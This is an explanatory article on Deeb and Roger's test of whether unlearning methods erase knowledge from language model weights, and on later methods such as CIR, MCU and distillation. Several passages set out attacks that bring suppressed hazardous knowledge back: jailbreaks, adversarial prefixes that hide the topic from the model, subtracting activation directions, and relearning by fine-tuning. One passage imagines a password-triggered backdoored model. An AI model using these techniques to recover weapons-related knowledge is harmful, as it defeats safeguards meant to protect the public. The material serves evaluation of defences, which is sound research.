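# Deeb and Roger's test of whether unlearning removes information from a language model's weights

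## Unlearning and how it was checked before October 2024

Machine unlearning is the attempt to stop a trained model from showing chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. In language models, the knowledge might be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. For some years it was unclear whether the available methods deleted such knowledge or only stopped the model from producing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (October 2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test meant to distinguish deletion from suppression.

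A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, several billion numbers in most of the models discussed here, determine what the function computes. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model learns most of its factual knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions but declines to answer some of them.

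A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen has still learned whatever its pretraining text contained about it, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave this as their main reason for wanting unlearning, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal information it does not contain. Developers could instead filter out the dangerous text and pretrain again, but Deeb and Roger consider that impractical given the size of the datasets, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, say the same of auditing data at that scale.

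Unlearning predates these worries. It grew out of European privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. In *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and Stone (2022) describe the strict standard used in that setting, exact unlearning, which requires that an adversary be unable to distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained on only the remaining data. They concede that this is hard to achieve in practice. Safety researchers care less about particular documents than about the knowledge itself, wherever the model got it, but they kept the privacy vocabulary. The forget set holds the facts that a model should lose, and the retain set holds the material on which it should perform as before.

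Deeb and Roger also need to distinguish hidden information from removed information, which older work could often avoid doing. Hidden information is still in the weights but does not show up in the model's answers, while removed information leaves no trace in the weights. They explain removal with a counterfactual. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had removed the founding year, the model's weights would be the same in either case, apart from random variation in training.

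Much of the safety work measures knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Specialists wrote questions on topics that border on hazardous knowledge or lead up to it, and removed anything they judged sensitive. The benchmark comes with collections of documents for the forget set, and researchers commonly use Wikipedia text as the retain set. A method does well if accuracy on WMDP falls towards 25% while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, stays the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP.

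Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is sensible for an ordinary model, but an unlearned model has been trained in a way that lowers its score, so the inference assumes that this training removed the knowledge.

### How three unlearning methods work

Training a language model minimises its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss falls as the model gives correct tokens higher probability. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's weights to increase the loss on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that gradient ascent made models forget chosen passages with little damage to larger models' general performance.

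Gradient difference, or GD, adds a counterweight:

Loss_GD = −Loss_forget + α × Loss_retain

Minimising this quantity raises the loss on the forget set, because of the minus sign, and lowers the loss on the retain set. The retain coefficient α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. At α = 0 the formula reduces to plain gradient ascent. Increasing α reduces damage to the model's other abilities but weakens unlearning, and a large α may leave the loss on the forget set nearly unchanged. The retain term matters because the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the optimiser can keep raising the forget loss and damaging the model.

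Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is the method that Li and colleagues published with their benchmark. It acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes layer by layer as it processes a text. In simplified form its loss is

Loss_RMU = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h denotes the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, h₀ the original model's activations at the same layer, u a random direction and c a scaling factor. The first term moves the activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless target, and the second keeps those on retain-set text close to their original values. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that steering activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which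 is why an RMU model tends to answer questions on the forget set wrongly or with nonsense. They also found the method less effective in the middle and later layers.

For random incorrect answer (RIA), Deeb and Roger take each multiple-choice question, write one plain statement for every wrong option, and train the model on those statements in the ordinary way, without reversing the loss or interfering with activations. For a question about the year the WHO was founded, the statements would give 1949 and other wrong years. The false answers then compete with the true one. As with GD, a coefficient on the retain loss controls the strength of the unlearning.

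GD and RIA score only the model's output probabilities, and RMU scores activations at one layer, so none of these objectives refers to where the model stores a fact. A small change that blocks access to the fact could satisfy any of them as well as a change that erases it, and is probably easier for the optimiser to find. Researchers therefore could not tell from a low score on the forget set whether the fact had been erased or only blocked, and had to look for other checks.

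### Questions, jailbreaks and probes

An obvious first check of unlearning is to question the model directly. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to unlearn the world of Harry Potter, using text in which generic terms replaced the specific ones. They had GPT-4 judge how well a model could continue passages about that world, and called this measure Familiarity. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the fine-tuned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. It scored 77% below the original on Familiarity but slightly above it on short-answer trivia about the same books. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity favoured the method, because a high score requires names and terms from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. A direct question therefore shows how readily a model gives out information in one format.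 A developer may want to know that about ordinary use, but it doesn't show whether the information is still in the weights.

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues for adding open-ended questions. Either format can make unlearning look more successful than the other does. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers by fine-tuning but failed to restore its sentence completions.

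Rephrased questions and jailbreaks go a step further. Lynch and colleagues translated their Harry Potter prompts into Spanish and Russian, where the unlearned model remained worse than the original, and tried two jailbreak prompts, which raised its Familiarity modestly. Doshi and Stickland, in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), which appeared shortly after Deeb and Roger's paper, got increases in accuracy of up to 1750% from simple changes of prompt. (That is a relative figure, and arithmetic requires a starting accuracy of about 5% or less.)

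A jailbreak that works is good evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but a failure may only mean that a different jailbreak was needed, and nobody can try them all. Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign of resilience. Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, modified the search to find a string that, when placed before the question, keeps the model from recognising the hazardous topic. This recovered most of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

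Linear probes test for information without relying on the model's answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read the correct answer off the model's activations. Lynch and colleagues found that probes did as well on the Harry Potter model as on the original for easy questions, so the information was still present. Li and colleagues found that probes did barely better than chance on the WMDP questions, and concluded that their method does more than superficially mask the knowledge.

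Failing to find an answer in a model's activations does not show that the information is gone from its weights, because activations reflect only what the model computes on a particular input. RMU makes the activations noisy when the model processes forget-set text, so later layers may not receive the input they need to work out the answer, even if the weights they would use are intact. Łucki and colleagues found this pattern. When they tried to read answers from the RMU model's activations at every layer, accuracy stayed close to chance. They then estimated, for each layer, the average direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations, and subtracted it while the model ran. Accuracy on the biology questions returned to its original level.

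This was some of the best evidence of the period, because the experimenters changed no weights and so can hardly have taught the model anything. But failing to restore accuracy this way doesn't show that the information is gone. The same subtraction restored less than half of the lost accuracy in a model treated with negative preference optimisation, a method related to gradient ascent. The experiment can't determine whether that method had removed the rest of the information or whether subtracting one direction per layer was too crude to recover it.

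Membership inference, a check from privacy research, estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. This is useful to someone who has asked for a document to be deleted, but a fact about a pathogen may appear in hundreds of documents. Deeb and Roger point out that even if one text was probably not in the training data, the fact may still have been.

### Relearning and the missing baseline

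The remaining check is to train the model again and measure how quickly it regains the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of passes through the forget set that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on that set. A short relearn time suggests much of the information was still there. The survey lists the measure as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation.

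In a study by Łucki and colleagues, RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five examples from the forget set raised its accuracy to 62.4%, though five examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Ten examples from the retain set, which should contain none of the answers, worked almost as well. For RMU, at least, this strongly suggests that the knowledge was still in the model and fine-tuning made it accessible again. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still treats the study as the most comprehensive attack on these methods, and repeats its conclusion that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

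Hu and colleagues tried more deliberately to separate relearning from learning. They removed hazardous knowledge by gradient ascent, then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs about the same subjects from public articles. They had first checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer the test questions. GPT-4 graded the model's free answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after the benign fine-tuning.

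A toy experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back too, although the new training text never included it. It returned every time after the longest fine-tuning when the original lists contained seven repetitions of the pair, but never when they contained only one. Gradient ascent had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark". The result also means that this kind of attack works best with text closely related to the target, but the closer the text, the harder it is to be sure that it doesn't reveal the target information.

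That worry is especially serious when a model is fine-tuned on the forget set itself. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books and brought its Familiarity close to the original model's. Hu and colleagues object that some of the test prompts have answers in those books. The model may therefore have either recovered its old knowledge or learned the answers again from the fine-tuning text.

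A comparison with a model that never had the knowledge would settle the matter. If such a model needs a thousand steps of fine-tuning to reach a given accuracy and the unlearned model needs fifty, the unlearned model had a head start. Researchers can make this comparison where retraining is practical. Lee and colleagues later trained small models from scratch with and without the unwanted material, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models unlearned by two of the methods it tested recovered sooner than models retrained without the data. For a large language model, the comparison requires a second pretraining run, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. Deeb and Roger call this the "lack of a reliable baseline". They add that some methods aim to make fine-tuning slower, so a long relearning time need not mean that any information has been removed.

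A tester could try to do without the baseline by fine-tuning on very few of the forgotten facts. This limits how much the model can learn anew, but it is a weak attack and may not recover knowledge that is still in the weights. Fine-tuning on many of the facts is a stronger attack, but it also teaches the model more of the answers. If accuracy then returns to its old level, the tester can't tell how much of the knowledge was in the weights all along and how much the fine-tuning added.

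## The test and its first results, October 2024 to February 2025

Deeb and Roger designed a strong attack that doesn't teach the model the answers it is tested on. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on several hundred of the facts it was meant to forget, then asks about others that can't be worked out from the first group. If the model answers those correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the fine-tuning, so they must still have been in the weights.

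### The definition and the procedure

The test approximates a strict definition of removal, which puts the counterfactual about the WHO's founding year into mathematical form. Let Y, a random variable, stand for the correct answer (1948 or 1949), θ for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

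Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The original weights θ depend on Y, because the training text gives the year. If I is zero, even an analyst of unlimited skill who examined the unlearned weights could only guess between the two years.

Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. A model can use general information about the WHO to rule out a founding date a million years ago, even after unlearning the actual date. But to choose between 1948 and 1949, it must have encountered the date itself.

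Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, since that would take many pretraining runs in worlds with different histories. Accuracy over many facts has to stand in for it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and should lose, and that are independent, meaning that someone who had all but one of them could not realistically guess the last.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
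3. Split them at random into two parts, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

Steps 4 and 5 are retraining on T (RTT). Fine-tuning on T should undo whatever stops the model from giving those answers, and the effect may carry over to V because the same unlearning covered both. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which unlearning adds a single inhibitor shared by all the forgotten facts, and fine-tuning on some of the facts removes it for the rest.

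RTT is one attack within a more general contest between a developer and an attacker:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

In the formula, the developer applies an unlearning method U to all the facts, both T and V. An attacker who has the resulting weights and the facts in T, but not those in V, then tries to get the model to answer questions about V. E is the average over random splits of the facts into T and V. The attacker picks the attack with the highest average accuracy, and the developer looks for the U that makes that accuracy as low as possible. RTT is only one possible attack, so its result is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

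Some readers thought the standard was too demanding. In the discussion under Roger's forum post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), one of them imagined using a magical scalpel to cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole shaped so that a little fine-tuning on related text would restore what was removed. A reply pointed out that an attacker could exploit such a hole too. The objection is also stronger for a plot, whose parts constrain one another, than for independent facts, such as an exact year that nothing else in the model determines.

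### Four sets of facts

An ideal dataset for the test would contain independent facts that the model already knows and that resemble what developers want models to unlearn. Deeb and Roger built four datasets, each with a different compromise among these properties.

The Years dataset consists of major 20th-century events and their dates. One question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. For MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects into ten broad categories with little in common. They put four categories in T and one in V, and used the other five as the retain set.

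WMDP needed more work because many of its questions overlap. Two are nearly identical questions about one executable file in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Others test a skill with a fixed template, such as finding the arguments that make a function return a certain value, so training on some would help a model answer the rest. WMDP-Deduped leaves out these questions, all of the chemistry questions, and any question that was too similar in meaning to another, as measured automatically. Only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. Most of the excluded questions were not really duplicates, but the strict filter made leakage between T and V less likely.

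Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years ("Aidan Li was born in 1965"). It was inspired by TOFU, Maini and colleagues' popular unlearning benchmark about invented people. No model could know these facts from pretraining, so the experimenters first had to teach them by fine-tuning. Because the years were random, they could be confident that the facts were independent of one another.

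Training on T should not raise accuracy on V in a model that has learned neither. Deeb and Roger tested this by running RTT on a model that had never seen the birthdays. The best accuracy they got was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that difference is probably luck, because they kept the best of many runs.

The same control isn't available for the other three datasets, since there is no copy of the model that has read nothing about, for example, the 20th century. The independence of their facts rests on filtering and on judgement, which can be wrong. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a multiple-choice version of TOFU in which each item concerns a different person. Fine-tuning on some items should teach nothing about the others, yet it significantly raised accuracy on held-out items, even in a model that had never seen the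 forget set. Perhaps the model learned patterns in how the questions were written. Such leakage could account for part of a recovery on WMDP-Deduped or MMLU. It seems less likely for Years, because the release date of Pac-Man is unlikely to help a model date a Spanish coronation.

### What retraining recovered

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain statements, which GPT-4o had written from the questions, but used the multiple-choice versions for RTT and for measuring accuracy. A method therefore couldn't succeed merely by impairing the model's performance on one format. Each dataset had five splits of 157 questions, four for T (628 questions) and one for V.

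Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and trained for six passes through T at each rate. They measured accuracy on V after every pass, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of V. With so few questions, the margin of error is up to about 5.5 percentage points.

The main results come from settings where accuracy on the retain questions fell by at most 5% of its original value, because unlearning that ruins the model is useless. RMU, which disturbs activations, and GD, which raises the loss on the forget set, lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably. RIA, which trains on wrong answers, lowered it less. RTT then brought accuracy close to its original level on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. For every method, the recovery rate on these pretrained facts was at least 88%.

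Deeb and Roger also tested whether the 5% limit had kept unlearning from removing the facts, since a method that must spare the rest of the model may be unable to remove them fully. On Years, they made RMU stronger until retain accuracy had dropped to 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Accuracy on the forgotten dates after RTT was still high, so the dates evidently remained in the weights even though the model had lost most of its usefulness. RTT often worked even when they left out the retain loss.

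The wording of the unlearning text affected how far accuracy initially fell. On WMDP-Deduped, GD did best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used the multiple-choice format and the loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than GD when the unlearning text was only related to the tested facts, which may mean RMU's effect spreads more widely. The GPT-4o statements gave the best balance across methods and are closer to what a developer would have available.

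A weak implementation of RMU could also have produced these results. To check for this, Deeb and Roger ran RTT on the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published, a version of Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights. They report similar results on models other than Llama 3.

RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, was harder to test. It adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make later fine-tuning fail, so it could defeat RTT without removing any information. Deeb and Roger took a model supplied by the inventors of RepNoise, divided its dataset into parts with little overlap, and searched through more learning rates and training lengths than usual. With the right settings, fine-tuning this model gave the same accuracy as fine-tuning the original. A tester who tried only one learning rate might have concluded that the information was gone, so a fair use of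 RTT has to include the search.

### Reading the recovery rate

The recovery rate compares two models after the same retraining:

Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

The original model also goes through RTT because fine-tuning on several hundred multiple-choice questions may make any model better at answering such questions. If the denominator were the original model's accuracy before RTT, this general improvement would count as recovered knowledge.

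In an invented example, the original model scores 70% on V after RTT, and the unlearned model scores 30% before RTT and 63% after it. The recovery rate is 63 ÷ 70, or 90%.

However, a model with none of the information still scores 25% by chance, which gives a recovery rate of 36% (25 ÷ 70) rather than zero. Subtracting those 25 points from both models' scores in the example lowers the recovery rate from 90% to 84% (38 ÷ 45). The correction is much larger for low rates, where most of the apparent recovery may be due to chance.

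Accuracy also gives a minimum for the mutual information in the definition. A question with four equally likely options starts with two bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the uncertainty that remains after a guess with error rate e to h(e) + e × log₂3 bits, where h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. At 63% accuracy, e is 0.37 and the limit is about 0.95 + 0.59 = 1.54 bits. The model must therefore supply at least 0.46 of the two bits per answer, on average. If T reveals nothing about V, that information came from the unlearned weights.

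At 25% accuracy the same calculation gives a minimum of zero bits. That minimum holds for every model, so it doesn't show that the information is absent. Deeb and Roger write that mutual information is "probably low" when accuracy is near chance, but they describe a case where it would not be. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on T might recover only the facts in T. A worse case comes up in the discussion under Roger's forum post. If someone found a way to make models truly resistant to fine-tuning, a developer could train one to give hazardous answers only when the prompt contained a password. RTT would then miss information that was still in the weights.

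### The birthday correction

The first version of the paper, published in October 2024, reported that RTT recovered the birthdays as well. A reviewer for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found that they had accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new name-birthday pairs and ran the experiments again. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but it was now below 35% with GD and RIA. The corrected paper, published in February 2025, credits the reviewer and describes the mistake in an appendix.

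RTT may have recovered almost nothing for GD and RIA. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the new recovery rate of below 35% means that accuracy on V was also below 35%, and the model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2%.

It is odd that a few duplicates changed so much. If the same name was in both T and V, fine-tuning on T would have taught the model the wrong year for the question in V, which should have lowered the recovery rate, not raised it. The appendix gives no explanation.

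Roger originally wrote in his forum post that, on every dataset, no technique came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. That conclusion still circulates, but it predates the correction and no longer holds for Random Birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove than the historical dates because the model learned them through fine-tuning, which makes relatively superficial changes that further training easily reverses. They cite *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" to them. This finding fits their explanation only loosely, because the experiments concerned procedural tasks, in which the wrapper changes how a model uses abilities it already has, whereas a random birthday is new information that the model has to store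 somewhere.

Another possible explanation is that the birthdays are random and unrelated to one another, so the model must memorise each one separately. Facts memorised this way may be easier to erase. Alternatively, the test may not work on them, because fine-tuning on T can't help the model recover V even if V is still in the weights. Under either version, recovery on Years should be intermediate, since the exact dates of historical events are also nearly unrelated to one another. But it was about as high as on MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, which counts against the explanation without ruling it out.

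Repetition may also matter. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them some biographies ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn questions and answers about the people's employers. Accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when asked to complete sentences from the biographies, a model kept about 20% more of its accuracy on the frequent group than on the rare one. All the facts were invented and learned in initial training, so the difference came from frequency. Major historical events appear in many documents in a pretraining corpus, while the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test appeared only in a small fine-tuning set.

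To separate these explanations, someone would have to mix invented birthdays into a pretraining corpus, vary how often they appear, and then unlearn them. Deeb and Roger leave the question open and stress that they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

Even so, the correction is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether a method can remove them. GD would appear to succeed on Random Birthdays and fail on Years. A researcher who tested only on fine-tuned facts could overestimate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining, which is what safety researchers mostly want to remove. *Behemoth* (2026), a benchmark built on fully synthetic data, raises a similar concern that models may store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts learned early in training.

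### Hiding birthdays on purpose

Low recovery on the birthdays could still mean that RTT is bad at finding facts of this kind. Deeb and Roger tested this by building a model that was certain to contain the birthdays. They fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers on Random Birthdays until accuracy reached 98%, then applied GD only to the second half. Unlearning could not change the weights trained on the birthdays, so it could only stop later layers from using them.

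They also made the hiding selective by using other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to withhold some people's birth years while still giving those of others. This should be harder to undo than hiding a whole topic, all of which a model might reveal after a little fine-tuning. GD needed many attempts and a long search for settings before it worked. In the best run, accuracy was 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set.

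RTT quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%, without repeated attempts. Deeb and Roger caution that the arrangement is artificial and that facts hidden in more natural ways might behave differently. But the result shows that RTT can recover random, unrelated facts when they are in the weights, so the low recovery after ordinary GD more likely reflects a real loss of information than the test's failure to detect information that remained.

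## Later methods and what a low recovery rate shows, 2025 and 2026

Every method that Deeb and Roger tried on pretrained facts had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Newer methods keep accuracy after RTT much closer to chance, and the models otherwise still work well. These methods came from attempts to explain why ordinary unlearning is so easy to undo.

### Shared directions and CIR

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning mostly damages representations that are too general. Suppose a developer trains a model to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The training could remove the link between France and Paris, but it could also make "Paris" less likely by partly damaging the model's representation of what "capital" means, or of the fact that an answer should follow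 "is". Fine-tuning on other facts then repairs this general damage, which makes "Paris" likely again.

To see how much of the weight change is general rather than specific to one fact, Sondej and Yang computed the update that unlearns that Paris is the capital of France and compared it with the updates for other sentences. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For "The capital of Spain is Madrid", the similarity was 0.84. They describe this as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly, but the figure measures how similar the updates are, not how much the model's recall of Madrid dropped. For the German sentence about the French capital, the similarity was only 0.54. Changing the fact but keeping the English wording therefore altered the update's direction less than translating the sentence did, which suggests that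 much of the update concerned the wording.

The overlap follows from how training changes a layer. For one token, the update is

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ

where a is the vector of activations entering the layer, g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, and η is the learning rate. The French and Spanish sentences produce nearly the same a and a fairly similar g, so they produce similar updates. CIR removes the common part of both vectors before multiplying them:

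1. Run the forget-set text through the model and record a and g at each MLP module, the part of a layer where Sondej and Yang take factual knowledge to be stored.
2. Compute the mean of the recorded vectors and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most. Directions that many texts share probably have little to do with any one fact.
3. Subtract from each a its component along the mean and along the leading principal components (24 in the final version). Do the same for g, with 36.
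4. Multiply what is left to get the weight update.
5. Recompute the principal components after each pass through the text, and stop when the loss on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, has risen by 0.1%.

CIR works with any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang paired it with their own loss, MLP breaking, which penalises a module's output for pointing in its original direction.

The 0.1% limit came from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack could restore accuracy lost after the retain loss had risen by more than 0.1%, but not accuracy lost earlier. Sondej and Yang found this limit by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models. They also use it to explain Deeb and Roger's results, but they describe Deeb and Roger's 5% limit on lost retain accuracy as a limit on the rise in retain loss. There is no fixed conversion between the two. The explanation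 may still be right, because a model's loss can rise noticeably before any of its multiple-choice answers change.

For their main test, Sondej and Yang took 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP-Deduped, choosing ones with short answers that Llama 3.1 8B could answer better than chance. They then tested the unlearned models with RTT. They report that CIR reduced accuracy after the attack by 80 times as much as the best older method on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mainly because the older methods had so little effect. Accuracy on biology started at around 64% and could fall by only about 40 points before reaching chance, so a factor of 80 means that the best older method lowered it by half a point or less. Sondej and Yang had let the older methods raise the WikiText loss by 3%. Allowing CIR a 1% rise brought hardly any further gain.

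### Unlearning along minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked what happens along each principal component of a model's activations. The first few, the dominant components, account for most of the variance. Gradient ascent changed the model mainly along these, and RTT often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. By treating the model's response to small weight changes as linear, Xiao and colleagues derived an approximate rule:

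Share recovered along component k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T_r)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T_r is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps to recover the same share. But more steps may not help much, because the gradients from different facts tend to cancel out along minor components.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the mean and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor components. A developer can use MCU together with CIR, because CIR filters the weight update while MCU filters the activations used to compute the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RTT, on Llama 3.1 8B.

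| Facts | Original model | RMU | MLP breaking + CIR | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

The Years result matters most here, since Deeb and Roger's own methods failed on that dataset. After RTT, RMU again lost nearly all its effect, while the combination in the last column ended six points above chance. The combination lowered MMLU only slightly, from 65.1% to 63.8%, while RMU lowered it to 56.8%. Xiao and colleagues don't report RTT on the original model, so these figures don't give a proper recovery rate. Dividing each method's accuracy after RTT by the original model's accuracy before RTT, with 25 points for guessing subtracted from both, gives roughly 14% for the combination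 and 91% for RMU.

CIR accounts for most of the improvement on WMDP. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the final cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. A control experiment provides better evidence for the reasoning behind MCU. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy after RTT was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

The smaller differences between methods are less reliable. V contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so MCU's three-point gain on biology is roughly one question. Replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique that searches for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, lowered the cybersecurity score further, to 28.5%, but gave worse results than MCU on the other two datasets.

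Xiao and colleagues also define accuracy as the average probability the model gives the correct option. A model that gave 31% to the right answer and 23% to each of the other three on every question would score 31%, even though its first choice was always right. Long fine-tuning usually makes a model more confident than that, so the actual gap is probably smaller, but the scores still can't be compared directly with the share of questions a model gets right.

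Since MCU acts on activations, an attacker might do better by targeting activations too. Xiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one to reproduce the original's MLP activations on T. After unlearning with gradient ascent, this attack brought accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions back to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's. After unlearning with CIR and MCU, accuracy reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. Against CIR and MCU, the attack recovered less than RTT on cybersecurity and only slightly more on biology, although Xiao and colleagues present it as stronger than RTT.

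### Distillation and a test across topics

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has lost that knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly. When they trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the oracle, so it had kept much of its knowledge of Korean. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

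That suggested distillation as a remedy. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and a randomly initialised student. The student relearned the unwanted material far more slowly than the teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on it. Because the student's weights start out random, it can learn a fact only from the distillation text and the teacher's predictions about that text, so it doesn't pick up information that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show up in those predictions.

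Distilling into a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise and β scales it. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is a fresh one. Larger values of α made the result more robust but made the repair take more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. On WMDP, Gemma 2 2B relearned more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

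The attacker trains on the forget set itself, and the tests measure how quickly the skill returns compared with the oracle, rather than a recovery rate. For small models, this comparison provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger lacked, and it doesn't depend on fine-tuning on one fact to bring back another.

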